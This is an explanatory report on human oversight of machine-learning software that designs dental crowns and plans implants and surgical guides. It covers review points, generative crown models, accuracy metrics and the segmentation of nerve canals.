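# Human oversight of AI-generated designs for dental prostheses and surgical guides

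## How digital crowns and surgical guides are made, and where people review them

A dental prosthesis replaces all or part of a tooth. A crown is a prosthesis that caps a damaged tooth. It can also sit on an implant, a screw that a surgeon sets into the jawbone in place of a root. Many surgeons use a surgical guide to place the implant where they planned. The guide is a template made for one patient that fits over the teeth, gum or bone and directs the drill.

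*Integration and Innovation in Digital Implantology* (Perez and Lombardi, 2025) traces the first digital workflow to Moermann and Brandestini, who in the mid-1980s scanned teeth and milled ceramic inlays to fit them. Laboratories adopted the method first, and it spread widely to dental practices only in the last decade. For most of that time, a person drew each shape on a screen. Machine-learning software now produces a first version of the crown, the implant position or the guide. In this report, a proposal is that first version before anyone has edited or approved it. An AI-generated design is any crown, implant plan or guide that began as a proposal, even if someone later changed it.

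The clinician is the dentist or surgeon who treats the patient. The technician works in a dental laboratory and designs, edits or checks the device. A review point is a step where a person can inspect, change or stop a design.

### A crown for a molar

A case report in Dental Tribune describes the first patient, a 29-year-old man with decay in his lower left second molar. He wanted to spend as little time in the chair as possible, and he and the clinician chose a crown made of zirconia, a hard ceramic. After giving a local anaesthetic, the clinician cut down the top and sides of the tooth to make room for the crown, a step called preparation. The edge of the prepared tooth, where the crown must end, is called the margin line.

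The clinician then recorded the teeth with an intraoral scanner, a handheld device that captures surfaces with light. The hardest part to capture is the margin, the edge where the tooth preparation ends. Mangano, Margiani and colleagues (2020) give two reasons in *An Experimental Strategy for Capturing the Margins of Prepared Single Teeth*. Soft impression material flows into the groove between tooth and gum and pushes the gum aside, which light cannot do, and blood can hide the margin altogether. They tried a different method on thirty patients, taking a small conventional impression of the prepared tooth, scanning it, and splicing the scan into the digital model so that the technician could see the margin.

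When a laboratory makes the crown, the dentist sends an order form with the scan. Kohli, Asyraf and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Quality of Dental Laboratory Prescription Forms*, note that this form is often the only written document the technician has to work from. The technician has to ask about or decide anything it omits. Conway Downey, Bennani and Veerasamy (2026), in *Key Factors Influencing the Adoption of CAD/CAM*, asked New Zealand dentists and technicians what these forms contain. Among the dentists, 97% said they specified the material but only 38% the type of margin, and 42% of the technicians said the margin type was usually missing. These percentages are rough because only 19% of the dentists and 40 technicians replied.

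Dentbird Crown, a web-based design program from the South Korean company Imagoworks, marked the margin line on the molar patient's scan and generated a crown shape from the neighbouring teeth and the occlusion (how the upper and lower teeth meet). The treating team moved the line by hand where the gum was irregular, reshaped the area near the neck of the crown so it could slide into place, and smoothed its contacts with the opposing tooth. They kept about 80% of the proposed shape, although the case report gives no method for that estimate. Without a proposed shape, a technician builds the whole surface on screen. Hosseinimanesh, Ghadiri and colleagues (2025), in *From Mesh Completion to AI Designed Crown*, describe much of that work as trial and error, especially shaping the natural grooves and the contacts with the opposing jaw.

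Next, a milling machine cuts the crown from a solid block, or a 3D printer builds it up in layers of resin. Because the zirconia crown would take longer to make, the team first made temporary crowns by both methods. They chose the printed one for the try-in, when the clinician sets a crown on the tooth and checks it before fixing it in place, and it needed no adjustment. A week later the gum was healthy and the bite was stable, and the team made the zirconia crown from the same file.

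Mangano and colleagues used a stricter try-in. They milled a copy of the final crown in grey polyurethane and ran a probe around its entire edge under magnification. They also checked its contacts with neighbouring teeth using floss and its bite using marking paper, then sent corrections to the technician before the zirconia crown was milled. They repeated the checks on the zirconia crown. Their protocol was to return it to the technician if it failed and cement it with a light-cured resin if it passed.

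### An implant and the guide that places it

The second patient, a composite, has lost one lower back tooth. The steps follow *An Overview of Digital Workflows for Precision Impact Dentistry*, an introduction for practising dentists by Rahman, Lee and colleagues.

The clinician needs two kinds of image. Cone-beam computed tomography (CBCT), a three-dimensional X-ray scan, shows bone and teeth. An intraoral scan shows teeth and gum. Because the teeth appear in both, a planner can combine the two images.

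First, in a step called segmentation, software or a person labels the parts of the CBCT scan, such as teeth, bone and the nerve canal. The planner then aligns the two images, which many authors call registration, by picking points that are easy to find in both, such as the tips of cusps, or by letting software find the match. With either method, Rahman and colleagues insist on checking that the tooth outlines from the two scans lie directly against each other on each CBCT slice. Pieralli, Lorenzini and colleagues, in *Static computer-assisted implant surgery in daily clinical practice*, note that AI now speeds up alignment but that dense metal in the mouth distorts the image enough to require manual work.

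The planner first places a virtual tooth in the gap, with the size and position of the future crown, and then fits an implant beneath it. Rahman and colleagues recommend at least 2.65 mm between the implant and the inferior alveolar nerve, which runs through the lower jaw, 1 to 1.5 mm between the top of the implant and the neighbouring teeth, and 2 mm of bone on the outer side. These aims can conflict with the best position for the crown, which may push the tip of the implant through the outer wall of the bone. The surgeon must then either move the implant and accept a more difficult restoration or keep the position and graft bone.

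The guide is designed only after that. Its underside follows the teeth in the intraoral scan. A tube sits over the gap. Its axis sets the direction of the drill, and its height, together with a stop on the drill, sets the depth. The required drill length is the implant length plus the thickness of the gum and the thickness of the guide. Small windows over some of the cusps let the surgeon see whether the guide is fully seated. A printer builds the guide in resin, and someone washes and cures it.

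During the operation, the surgeon places the guide on the teeth, checks that it does not rock, and drills through the tube. In fully guided surgery, the surgeon also inserts the implant through the same tube.

### Who does each step

Clinicians do the first and last steps of each workflow. They prepare the tooth and later cement the crown, or order the CBCT and later drill the bone. The steps in between can be done elsewhere.

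In a laboratory workflow, the technician marks the margin line, designs and mills the crown, and may also print the guide. In a chairside workflow, all of this happens in the practice, though the dentist doesn't always do it. In the practice featured in Dental Products Report's *How to Use Medit, exocad to Produce IPS e.max Crowns In-House*, dental assistants make every design and a clinician oversees them. Kurbad (2019) also allows specially trained staff to take over parts of a single-visit workflow. Outsourcing adds a designer or planner at an outside centre. Many clinicians send part of the digital work to such centres, according to *Digital Implant Planning and Surgical Guides* (2021). The centre can prepare an implant plan, but the surgeon still has to accept the implant's position.

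Practices often mix these arrangements. Among the New Zealand dentists who used digital design or manufacture, 65% milled at least some crowns and other fixed prostheses themselves, 57% used a laboratory in their own town, and 16% sent work abroad. Distance from the laboratory can hinder communication. In *Interrelationship between dental clinicians and laboratory technicians*, an interview study, one dentist said communication was poor because technicians were not in the clinic, where they could have seen the patient.

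The two professions also disagree about who leads. About 39% of the New Zealand dentists said that dentists mainly took the initiative in planning and design, compared with 15% of the technicians. Conway Downey and colleagues suspect that dentists are only partly aware of the decisions technicians make. If they are right, some clinicians receive crowns without knowing about all the choices made in designing them.

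### Review points for the crown

| Review point and usual reviewer | What the reviewer sees | What can still change | What a missed error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1. Scan, with the patient in the chair (clinician) | The prepared tooth and gum, enlarged on a screen | Everything: dry the tooth, move the gum, recut, rescan | Nobody later in the chain can see the true edge |
| C2. Scan and order on arrival (technician) | The same surface and the form, without the patient | A call to the clinician, a new scan | A guess at the margin or the material |
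| C3. Margin line (technician or chairside designer) | The proposed line on the scan | The line, point by point | A crown that stops short of the edge or overhangs it |
| C4. Finished design (technician, clinician or both) | The virtual crown, with a colour map of its contacts | Shape, contacts, path of insertion | A wasted crown and another appointment |
| C5. Try-in (clinician) | The physical crown on the tooth | Polish, remake or rescan | A permanent crown with a gap or a faulty bite |

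A chairside workflow has no C2, because the people who took the scan also accept it and no second professional reviews it. When the design is outsourced, C2 remains, but the person who performs it may never have spoken to the clinician.

Errors at C3 have the most far-reaching effects, because the crown's edge follows the margin line. *Marginal Fit Evaluation of Zirconia Copings Based on Conventional and Digital Impressions* describes how a gap at that edge lets plaque collect, which can lead to new decay, gum disease and eventually the loss of the crown. This damage takes time to develop, and the patient may feel nothing wrong when the crown is fitted.

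Some faults reach C5. *Artificial intelligence in fixed implant prosthodontics* covers 106 implant crowns, six of which had an unacceptable bite when the clinicians went to fit them. Five touched the opposing teeth too early and one did not touch them at all. The clinicians polished and fitted two of the six and sent the other four back to the technician, losing time and material.

### Review points for the guide

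| Review point and usual reviewer | What the reviewer sees | What can still change | What a missed error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1. CBCT and intraoral scan (clinician) | The full volume of the jaw and the tooth surfaces | Either scan, though a new CBCT means more X-rays | Distorted anatomy beneath the whole plan |
| G2. Segmentation and alignment (planner) | Tooth outlines from both scans on each slice; the marked nerve | The match and the labels | An implant in the wrong place relative to the real jaw |
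| G3. Implant plan (surgeon, with the dentist who will make the crown) | The virtual implant in cross-section, with its distances to nerve, roots and bone surface | Size, position and angle; whether to graft; whether to operate | An accurate guide to a bad position |
| G4. Guide design (planner or surgeon) | Tube, drill length, support, windows | All of these, until printing | A hole of the wrong depth, or a guide that breaks |
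| G5. Seating check (surgeon) | The printed guide on the teeth, through its windows | Stop, plan again, reprint | A tilted guide and a tilted hole |
| G6. Drilling and placement (surgeon) | The hole as it deepens and, if the gum is open, the bone | The steps that remain | Injury to a nerve or root, or an implant that cannot carry the planned crown |

Rahman and colleagues treat poor seating at G5 as a sign of an earlier error in the digital work and advise repeating the planning and fabrication. A surgeon who instead grinds the guide until it fits may still miss the planned position. *Optimizing Static Computer-Assisted Implant Surgery*, by da Mata Santos, Lazarin and Arora, adds that pinning a badly seated guide to the jaw keeps it in the wrong position. It cites one study in which about 85% of guides fitted well and another in which up to half needed some adjustment. The first had only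 20 patients and the second was preliminary, so neither gives a dependable rate. Some of the misfit may arise after printing, since resin guides can change shape in storage.

### Reversible and irreversible errors

Clinicians can correct almost any error in a crown's design before the crown is cemented, although they cannot undo the drilling of the tooth. They can try the finished crown on the tooth, test the features that matter, and send it back. In the molar case, the temporary crown also served as a week-long trial of the final shape. After cementation, a high spot can still be polished away, but a bad margin usually means cutting the crown off and starting again.

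There is no equivalent trial for a guide. Its underside comes from the intraoral scan, but the drill's direction and depth come from a plan drawn on the CBCT. If the planner misaligned the two images by 2 mm, or marked the nerve canal in the wrong place, the guide would still seat on the teeth without rocking and show full contact at every window. G5 tests only the fit to the teeth, so it can't show where the drill will end up in the bone.

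That error may be discovered only at G6, or on an X-ray afterwards. According to Rahman and colleagues, surgeons sometimes find partway through that a nerve or other structure is nearer than expected, that the implant has too little grip, or that the wall of the bone has a defect. The surgeon can then put the guide aside and continue by hand, or stop, but can't restore the bone already drilled. Guided surgery also lets the surgeon work through a small hole punched in the gum instead of lifting it, which spares the patient discomfort but removes the surgeon's direct view of the bone. Even a correct plan carries some risk. *Digital Implant Planning and Surgical Guides* reports that the average deviation between planned and final position is more than 1 mm in some cases, even with a guide. That is a large part of the 2.65 mm that Rahman and colleagues leave above the nerve. Perez and Lombardi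 therefore tell planners to allow for this inaccuracy in their safety distances.

The most informative check of a crown comes late, when it is in the patient's mouth but can still be remade. The surgeon's last chance to check an implant's position and change it without any harm to the patient comes before drilling, and that check depends on images.

Software is changing what people do at these points. Lombardi and Perez (2025), in the second part of *Integration and Innovation in Digital Implantology*, describe AI tools for segmentation, alignment, implant planning and crown design, many of them still at an early stage of clinical testing, and expect human oversight to remain necessary. In one comparison they report, of crowns for implants in the back of the mouth, software alone took about 83 seconds per crown, software followed by a technician's corrections took about 322, and conventional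 computer-aided design took about 371. Most of the time in the combined workflow went on inspecting and correcting an existing shape. This differs from drawing the shape because a technician who traces a margin line by hand has to look at the whole edge, while one who receives a finished line can approve it without looking.

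## How software generates a crown or other prosthesis

Dental companies sell several things as AI design. In automated design, software does a step that a person used to do, sometimes using only fixed rules. In AI-assisted design, a trained model does part of the work and a person finishes it. In generative design, a trained model produces a new shape instead of choosing a stored one. A product can be all three at once. *IntelliDent*, an online framework for crowns, passes each scan through a chain of trained models and ordinary geometric scripts.

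Software can adapt a tooth from a library, complete a missing shape, or sample one of several possible shapes. Each method tends to produce different errors, so how the software produced the shape matters more to a reviewer than how the software is labeled.

### Adapting, completing and sampling

Conventional design programs start from a library of standard teeth, which technicians reshape to fit the patient. *From Full and Partial Intraoral Scans to Crown Proposal* (Kunwar, Parajuli and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automates much of that work. The software uses the shapes of the neighbouring and opposing teeth to pick the most similar crown from a library. It enlarges or shrinks the crown in steps of 1% until it just touches the teeth on either side, then shrinks it by another 1%. On a back tooth, it also lowers any cusp (a raised point on the chewing surface) that collides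 with the opposing tooth. This process takes about three minutes. The clinician then cuts the crown to the margin line and checks its contacts.

A library crown keeps its sharp grooves because a person modelled them, but the rules for fitting it are cruder. Shrinking a 10 mm wide crown by a final 1% opens a gap of about 0.05 mm on each side, and loose contacts trap food. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *MADCrowner* that technicians commonly let the crown overlap its neighbours slightly instead, so that the clinician can adjust the contact in the mouth.

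In the completion approach, software fills in the crown as a missing piece of the scan. DMC, a model by Hosseinimanesh and colleagues, takes in points from the prepared tooth, the two teeth beside it and the three nearest teeth in the opposing jaw, and predicts the points of the crown. During training, the software compares each prediction with the patient's real crown and adjusts the model to bring the two closer. After training, the model always produces the same crown from a given scan.

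Training a model to minimize average error causes problems when several crowns would be equally good. If half the technicians place a groove slightly to the left and half slightly to the right, the prediction with the smallest average error may be one shallow dip across both places, which no technician would make. Wei and colleagues call the result a "smoothed average" and say that missing grooves are a weakness of their own model too.

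A sampling model represents a range of plausible crowns and draws one at random. Running it twice on the same scan gives two different crowns, each with a clearly defined groove. A technician who dislikes a proposal can ask for another, which may be better or worse.

### Earlier methods

Glidewell, a large American dental laboratory, tried several methods of generating crowns, according to the company's own account in *Fewer Remakes, Faster Seatings* (Azernikov, 2025). Its engineers first wrote rules that imitated technicians. Then they searched millions of old cases for one that resembled the new patient's and reused its crown. Neither method gave the results they wanted, so they turned to a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of two networks that both improve with training. One produces crowns, and the other is trained to distinguish them from real designs.

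Hwang, Azernikov and colleagues (2018) published the method behind Glidewell's CrownAI in *Learning Beyond Human Expertise with Generative Models for Dental Restorations*. They converted each scan to a depth image, a flat picture in which brightness records height. Their network received a picture of the jaw without the crown and produced one with the crown filled in.

In their experiments, 53% of the generated crowns cut into the opposing teeth when the software had only the prepared jaw as input. Adding the opposing jaw and the gap between the jaws reduced this to 1.7%. Training the software to make the pattern of gaps under its crowns resemble the pattern under technicians' crowns reduced it further, to about 1%. On 243 harder cases, the best version still failed in 7.8%. The researchers had picked these cases because every technician's design for them had failed the same check, so the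 results don't show whether software or technicians do better in ordinary work.

Azernikov writes that Glidewell trained the system on cases selected from the company's store of about 30 million, and that its founder, Jim Glidewell, reviewed the system's crowns every day for months. In an earlier company experiment, technicians who judged the same crowns agreed within small groups, but the groups disagreed with one another. The software's standard for a good crown therefore partly reflects the company's own preferences. By the company's count, more than 4 million patients now wear crowns that began as the software's designs.

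A depth image records only what is visible from one direction, so it loses the sides of the crown and often the margin. Researchers moved on to point clouds, which are sets of points on a surface in three dimensions, and DMC belongs to that stage. Dental practices still use flat images, though. Dentbird Crown, which generated the proposed crown for the molar patient, is based on two-dimensional deep learning, according to *Morphological effects of input data quantity in AI-powered dental crown design* (Broll, Goldhacker and colleagues, 2025).

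### CrownGen: a crown out of random points

*CrownGen* (Bae, Son and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Hong Kong that can propose up to six crowns in one run. The intraoral scan is first segmented into single teeth, and the software represents each tooth by 1,024 points. Each point has coordinates, a code for the tooth's place in the mouth, and a 0 or 1 that shows whether it belongs to an existing tooth or a missing crown. Because every tooth is a separate object, a technician can leave a damaged neighbouring tooth out of the input.

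A small network next predicts where each crown belongs. For each gap, it outputs a cylinder defined by three coordinates for the centre, a radius and a height. Bae and colleagues tested it on 16,368 simulated gaps. The mean overlap between predicted and true cylinders was 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, with second molars lowest at 0.86. The cylinder sets the crown's position and size, and the next stage determines its rotation and shape.

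The shape comes from diffusion. During training, the software takes real teeth and adds random noise to their points in 1,000 small steps. After *t* steps, a coordinate that began as x₀ has become

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where ε is random noise drawn from a bell curve. The amount of noise in each step, βₜ, rises from 0.0001 at the start to 0.02 at the end. With αₜ = 1 − βₜ, the quantity ᾱₜ is the product of all the α values up to step *t*. At step 250, the new coordinate is about 0.72 times the original plus 0.69 times the noise. By step 1,000, less than 1% of the original is left and the tooth has become a shapeless cloud. The network's task in training is to estimate ε from the noisy cloud, given the surrounding teeth and the cylinder.

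To propose a crown, the software runs the process backwards. It starts with random points in the cylinder and repeats one calculation 1,000 times:

xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − βₜ / √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √αₜ + σₜ · η

Here ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise. The first part of the formula removes a little of that noise and rescales what remains. The second part adds fresh noise, η, scaled by σₜ, which shrinks as the crown takes form. The last step adds no noise. The starting points and the added noise are random, so each run gives a somewhat different crown.

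A crown also has to suit the teeth around it. At several stages inside the network, the description of each tooth takes in information from all the others, a mechanism known as attention. Bae and colleagues weight it by distance. They list the teeth in a zigzag, so that the upper second molar stands next to the lower second molar and the first molars follow. For teeth *i* and *j*, the network computes a score eᵢⱼ from how well their features match and how far apart they stand in the list. It then converts the scores to weights that add up to one:

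weight of tooth *j* for tooth *i* = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

The antagonist and the adjacent teeth can thus influence the crown more than teeth across the mouth. The system measures distance by counting places in the list, so two teeth with a wide gap between them are as close as two that touch. Only their coordinates record the gap. The complete system had an average surface error 20% lower than a version without these attention layers and 35% lower than a version without the cylinders.

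The output is still a cloud of points, but a milling machine needs a continuous surface. Another network adds points and estimates which way the surface faces at each one. Poisson reconstruction then uses those directions to calculate which parts of a three-dimensional grid lie inside the crown, and a standard algorithm draws the surface around them. Generating the points takes about 85 seconds on a single graphics card, however many crowns the case needs.

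CrownGen generates only the part of the crown above the gum. An existing design program must then bend the lower edge to meet the margin line, so a person still has to check that line at review point C3.

The training data limits the conclusions that the results can support. Bae and colleagues developed the system on 1,794 scans, only 430 of which had all 28 required teeth. An early version of the model generated the missing teeth in the rest, and the final version was trained on those generated teeth as well. The researchers excluded severe malocclusion, such as an extensive crossbite or open bite, and digitally straightened milder cases. All 496 dentitions in their geometric test were complete, healthy and well aligned, so there is little reason to expect the same accuracy in a patient with an unusual bite. In a separate test on 26 real restorations, a technician finished each proposal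 before dentists rated it.

*DM-CFO* (2026) also uses diffusion to fill several gaps at once, and adds a penalty during optimisation to reduce collisions between neighbouring teeth.

### CrownFusion: a crown stored as a picture

About a thousand points is a small number for a chewing surface with narrow grooves. *CrownFusion* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with denser points. Two of its authors work for 3Shape, a Danish dental software company, and the scans came through the company's software.

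The design surface of a crown is open at the bottom, like a thimble, so software can flatten it onto a disc. The rim of the crown becomes the edge of the disc, and the chewing surface ends up in the middle. A fisheye transformation then enlarges the middle to give the grooves more room. The software lays a grid of pixels over the disc to make a geometry image, in which each pixel stores the three coordinates of a point on the crown instead of a colour. To recover the crown, the software joins neighbouring pixels into small triangles, which avoids Poisson reconstruction and the smoothing that often comes with it.

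This format let Ye and colleagues reuse the compression network of FLUX, a model for ordinary pictures. The network reduces a geometry image to a compact code and can restore the image from that code. They had to train it further on crowns because a small error in the code becomes a bump or dent in the crown. A second network performs the diffusion on the codes instead of on the full images, which is why the method is called latent diffusion.

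The software uses the tooth's surroundings to guide each step, a technique called conditioning. The inputs are the margin line and a point cloud of the neighbouring teeth, the opposing tooth and its neighbours. The opposing tooth helps determine the chewing surface, the neighbouring teeth help show where cusps and grooves should go, and the margin line fixes the lower edge.

CrownFusion takes about five minutes to produce eight proposals for one patient. In Ye and colleagues' samples, the grooves and smaller ridges vary while the outline stays mostly the same, though they found isolated cases with more variation than a clinician would want. Two dental professionals who reviewed the crowns praised their well-defined chewing surfaces, but noticed that some sides were too flat where they met the neighbouring tooth and that the anatomy did not always suit the rest of the mouth. The researchers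 have so far tested only the upper right first molar, and the method does not yet handle cases with a missing neighbouring tooth.

### MADCrowner and the edge of the crown

MADCrowner, which appeared in March 2026, identifies the margin line in a separate step. One network labels the points of the scan that belong to the prepared tooth, and the software takes the boundary of that region as the margin. A second network deforms a library template to suit the surrounding teeth, first roughly and then in finer detail. Training penalizes errors in the final, most detailed version of the crown more heavily at the margin and in sharply curved areas.

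Poisson reconstruction always produces a closed surface, so a generated crown has a sealed base where the tooth should go. MADCrowner cuts the base away along the margin and moves the cut edge onto the predicted margin line. This step reduced the largest distance between the generated crown and the technician's from an average of 4.0 mm to 1.0 mm.

The cut can only be as accurate as the margin line it follows. On 100 test scans, the largest distance between the predicted and annotated margins averaged 0.33 mm, and on a larger collection of cases it averaged more than 0.5 mm. Since the software moves the crown's edge onto its own predicted line, the two match on screen even where the line is wrong. A reviewer who checks only that the crown meets the line will miss the error, so the reviewer also needs to check that the line matches the tooth in the scan.

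Wei and colleagues also write that whole crowns tend to fail when the tooth is poorly prepared (too little removed or an irregular surface), when the scan of the neighbouring teeth has holes, or when a neighbouring or opposing tooth is missing. The crown may then have a poor shape or the wrong contacts with the opposing jaw.

### Why a close match can hide a high spot

Most researchers judge a generated crown by its distance from a reference, either the patient's natural tooth or a technician's design. The usual measure is the Chamfer distance. The software measures the distance from each point on the generated crown to the nearest point on the reference and takes the mean of these distances. It then does the same from the reference to the generated crown. Broll and colleagues average the two means, while others add them.

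A generated crown can score better than another on mean distance from the reference and still have a cusp that is too high. For example, crowns A and B might each have 1,000 points. On crown A, 990 points lie 0.05 mm from the reference and 10 points on one cusp are 0.5 mm too high, so the mean distance is (990 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.5) ÷ 1,000 = 0.0545 mm. On crown B, every point lies 0.06 mm away, so the mean is 0.06 mm. Crown A scores better if the distances measured from the reference to each crown are the same. But if the reference cusp just touched the opposing tooth, a patient with crown A would hit the high cusp while the teeth were still half a millimetre from closing.

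Hosseinimanesh and colleagues square the distances, which gives large errors more weight. Crown A then scores 0.0050 mm², and crown B scores better at 0.0036 mm². If crown A had two high points instead of ten, it would again score better, at 0.0030 mm². The choice of formula can reverse a ranking, and readers cannot compare squared with unsquared figures from different papers.

Chamfer distance also ignores direction, so a cusp 0.5 mm too low, which would leave the tooth out of contact, scores the same as one 0.5 mm too high. The calculation does not include the opposing tooth. The Hausdorff distance, which measures the error at the single worst point, would reveal the error in crown A. It does not show where that point is, however, and Wei and colleagues note that the largest error is often at the margin.

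Ye and colleagues therefore measured the bite directly. They counted how many of 1,000 sampled points intersected the opposing teeth and calculated the overlap area. They compared CrownFusion with DMC and VBCD, an earlier completion model by some of the MADCrowner team.

| Source of the crown | Chamfer distance from the technician's crown (mm) | Intersecting points out of 1,000 | Area of overlap (mm²) |
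|---|---|---|---|
| DMC | 0.433 | 256 | 1.110 |
| VBCD | 0.353 | 143 | 2.363 |
| CrownFusion | 0.412 | 127 | 0.612 |
| Technicians | reference | 12 | 0.044 |

VBCD's crowns were the closest in shape to the technicians' crowns but had by far the largest area of overlap. CrownFusion's crowns were less similar in shape, and their area of overlap was about a quarter of VBCD's. They still had more than ten times as many intersecting points as the technicians' crowns.

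The technicians' figure of 12 probably understates the rate in routine laboratory work. When Ye and colleagues assembled their 11,513 scans, they excluded crowns that significantly intersected the opposing teeth, along with crowns whose surfaces were too smooth, so the technicians' worst bites were not counted. The exclusion does not excuse the software's performance, because the software trained on the same cleaned collection and so had mostly well-fitting crowns as examples.

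Broll and colleagues found a similar split between shape and bite in crowns from Dentbird, a commercial product. They scored the crowns on six measures, including Chamfer distance, depth of penetration into the antagonist, and the number and position of contact points. The median correlation between measures was 0.19, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, so a good score for shape did little to predict good contacts. CrownGen's test on 496 dentitions measured only similarity to the natural tooth, so it cannot show how often those crowns would have been too high.

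### What the scan leaves out

CrownGen, CrownFusion and MADCrowner all work from a static scan, with no recording of jaw movement. Broll and colleagues distinguish static contacts, which occur when the teeth are fully closed, from dynamic contacts, which occur as the jaw moves. A cusp that clears the opposing tooth in the closed position can hit it when the patient chews sideways. The intersection counts above cover only the closed bite.

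Their inputs also contain no medical history or record of grinding habits. A scan can show worn teeth, but not whether the patient still grinds them, has jaw pain, or had an earlier crown break on the same tooth. The clinician can ask about these things, but the technician depends on an order form that often lacks much simpler details.

Sometimes the scan covers too little of the mouth. Broll and colleagues took full scans from 30 patients with healthy teeth, digitally removed a lower first molar, and used Dentbird to design a replacement. When they supplied only the adjacent teeth and the teeth opposite, the software failed to identify the correct tooth in 23 cases, and a person had to select it. In four cases it produced something that did not resemble a tooth. Scanning one quadrant of the mouth and the teeth opposite largely solved both problems. A full-jaw scan brought no further significant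 improvement.

exocad, a German company that makes the design program DentalCAD, publishes comparable limits for its own product. According to exocad's *AI Crown Design*, the user must supply a scan of the antagonist and at least one adjacent tooth. For the best results, the scan should cover at least four teeth and the surrounding gum, with few holes. The company warns that unusual arrangements of teeth can reduce accuracy, such as extra teeth, teeth that never developed, or molars and canines shaped like premolars. Braces, leftover plaster and stray fragments in the scan can also spoil the result.

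The user can set the desired distance to the opposing tooth and to the neighbouring teeth, the size of the side contacts, and a preference for smooth or detailed surfaces. exocad calls these settings rough guidance that the AI might not follow exactly, so the technician still has to measure the distances in the proposal. exocad sometimes recommends a negative distance, which makes the crown overlap the opposing tooth so that the technician can cut it back to an exact contact. An overlap in a proposal can be deliberate, but one that remains in the finished design is a high spot. Ye and colleagues add that correcting overlaps on the chewing surface takes a lot of manual sculpting.

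### Bridges, dentures and removable frameworks

A bridge replaces a missing tooth with an artificial one, called a pontic, joined to crowns on the teeth beside the gap. Each tooth in the bridge is a unit. In October 2025, exocad released a version of DentalCAD with access to AI design for several units (exocad, 2025). Dental Tribune's *exocad launches DentalCAD 3.3 Chemnitz* reports a limit of three adjacent crowns or a three-unit bridge, at the back of the mouth only. 3Shape also offers AI proposals for bridges and counts a three-unit bridge as three designs. Shining 3D's tool handles only single premolars and molars, not bridges or veneers, according to the company's *AI Design(Step by Step)*.

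Some companies claim much more. DentalTwin's *What is DentaBRIDGE?* advertises automatically designed bridges of up to 14 units, with a technician reviewing every case. Azernikov writes that Glidewell also uses its software for long-span bridges, but gives no separate error rate for them.

Besides well-shaped teeth, a bridge needs joints thick enough not to break, and the whole piece has to slide onto all its supporting teeth in one direction. CrownGen can propose a pontic because it does not need a prepared tooth to find the position, but it produces separate crowns that someone still has to join in a design program. exocad's *DentalCAD Chemnitz* (2026) describes a DentalCAD mode for adjusting several teeth together, which adapts their chewing surfaces in real time. The technician then works on the bridge as a whole, and a change to one unit can alter the next.

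Much of the recent automation in denture design concerns the parts under the teeth. A hybrid denture is a row of artificial teeth on a bar held in place by implants. In February, exocad (2026) released a version of its PartialCAD program that generates this bar. The user designs the upper part in DentalCAD, and the software then generates a bar to fit beneath it. Dental Tribune's *Exocad launches PartialCAD 3.3 Chemnitz with split denture workflow* (2026) describes this as a guided workflow. Because the software derives the bar from the user's design, an error in the upper part can carry over into the bar.

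Dentists often use removable partial dentures when a patient has lost more than four or five teeth in a row. The denture's framework has a connector that joins its parts, rests that sit on the remaining teeth, clasps that grip them, and a base that lies on the gum. Bae and colleagues place such frameworks outside CrownGen's scope because the designer's main concern is the arrangement of those parts rather than the anatomy of a crown.

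## How software plans an implant and generates its surgical guide

Implant planning software produces four outputs. The anatomical map shows where the bone, teeth and nerve canal lie. The implant plan sets the implant's size, position and angle. The guide geometry is the shape a printer will build, and the drilling instructions list which drills to use and how deep each should go. Each output depends on the earlier ones, so a mistake in the map can affect the drilled hole. Lombardi and Perez describe such errors carrying through to the surgery and the crown.

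Approving one output does not approve the others, since a surgeon can check the implant plan carefully and never look at the height of the sleeve, the tube in the guide that directs the drill. The outputs may also be separate files. Exocad's implant program, exoplan, produces a planning report, a surgical protocol and a printing file, according to a summary of its US regulatory filing on Innolitics. If the surgeon moves the implant after a technician has exported the guide, the exported guide will still direct the drill to the old position.

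Relu, a company in Leuven, Belgium, makes software that covers most of this chain. In *Clinical Applicability of Artificial Intelligence–Driven Implant Planning and Surgical Guide Design* (2026), Dawood, Elgarba and colleagues used the software to plan implants and guides for 35 patients, each missing one upper front tooth.

### The anatomical map

A CBCT scan is a block of small cubes called voxels, each with a grey value. Relu's software uses neural networks known as U-Nets to label each voxel as tooth, bone, nerve canal or another structure. A U-Net compresses the image to capture its overall layout, then expands it to label the details. The software first finds roughly where a structure is, then traces its outline more finely.

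Researchers usually score the result with the Dice coefficient, which measures overlap:

Dice = 2 · |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Here A is the set of voxels the software labelled and B is the set an expert labelled. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and Dawood and colleagues cite an average of 0.938 for Relu's platform. As with the Chamfer distance for crowns, a good score doesn't rule out a serious local error. A trace that missed a tenth of the nerve canal but was otherwise perfect would score 0.95, and the missing tenth might lie directly under the planned implant. *Segmentation IA des CBCT* (2026), a French orthodontic paper, also addresses errors in surface models whose segmentation scores are high.

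Lawand and colleagues reviewed common types of segmentation error, in which the software draws a boundary in the wrong place, includes too much or too little, or labels one structure as another. Errors can arise from metal, patient movement or unusual anatomy, and where a single voxel contains two tissues and its grey value blends both. Lawand and colleagues demonstrated these errors and the tools for correcting them in four programs (coDiagnostiX, BlueSkyPlan, Atomica and Relu) and found that limited editing tools often hinder correction. Their narrative review used the programs only as illustrations, so it does not show which one makes the fewest mistakes.

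The nerve canal in the lower jaw matters most for safety. *Assessing the accuracy of artificial intelligence in mandibular canal segmentation* cites nerve injury rates from 0.4% to 13.4% for procedures such as implant placement and wisdom tooth removal. The study compared AI traces of the canal with traces that experts made semi-automatically. The median distance between them was 0.29 mm, and 88% of cases were within 0.5 mm. The distance was slightly larger in patients with an impacted wisdom tooth.

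In some patients the canal splits in two. *A customised 3D U-Net model for bifid mandibular canal segmentation and detection* reports Dice scores of about 0.91 for ordinary canals and 0.77 for split ones. The model found only about 70% of the voxels in the split canals. Most errors were smaller than a millimetre, and they clustered near the fork and near the loop the nerve makes at the front of the jaw.

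Scan quality also affects the map. A study summarised on Relu's website found that Dice scores varied by up to 25% depending on real-world conditions such as voxel size, scan orientation and the presence of metal. A good average score on one hospital's scanner may therefore not hold in another practice.

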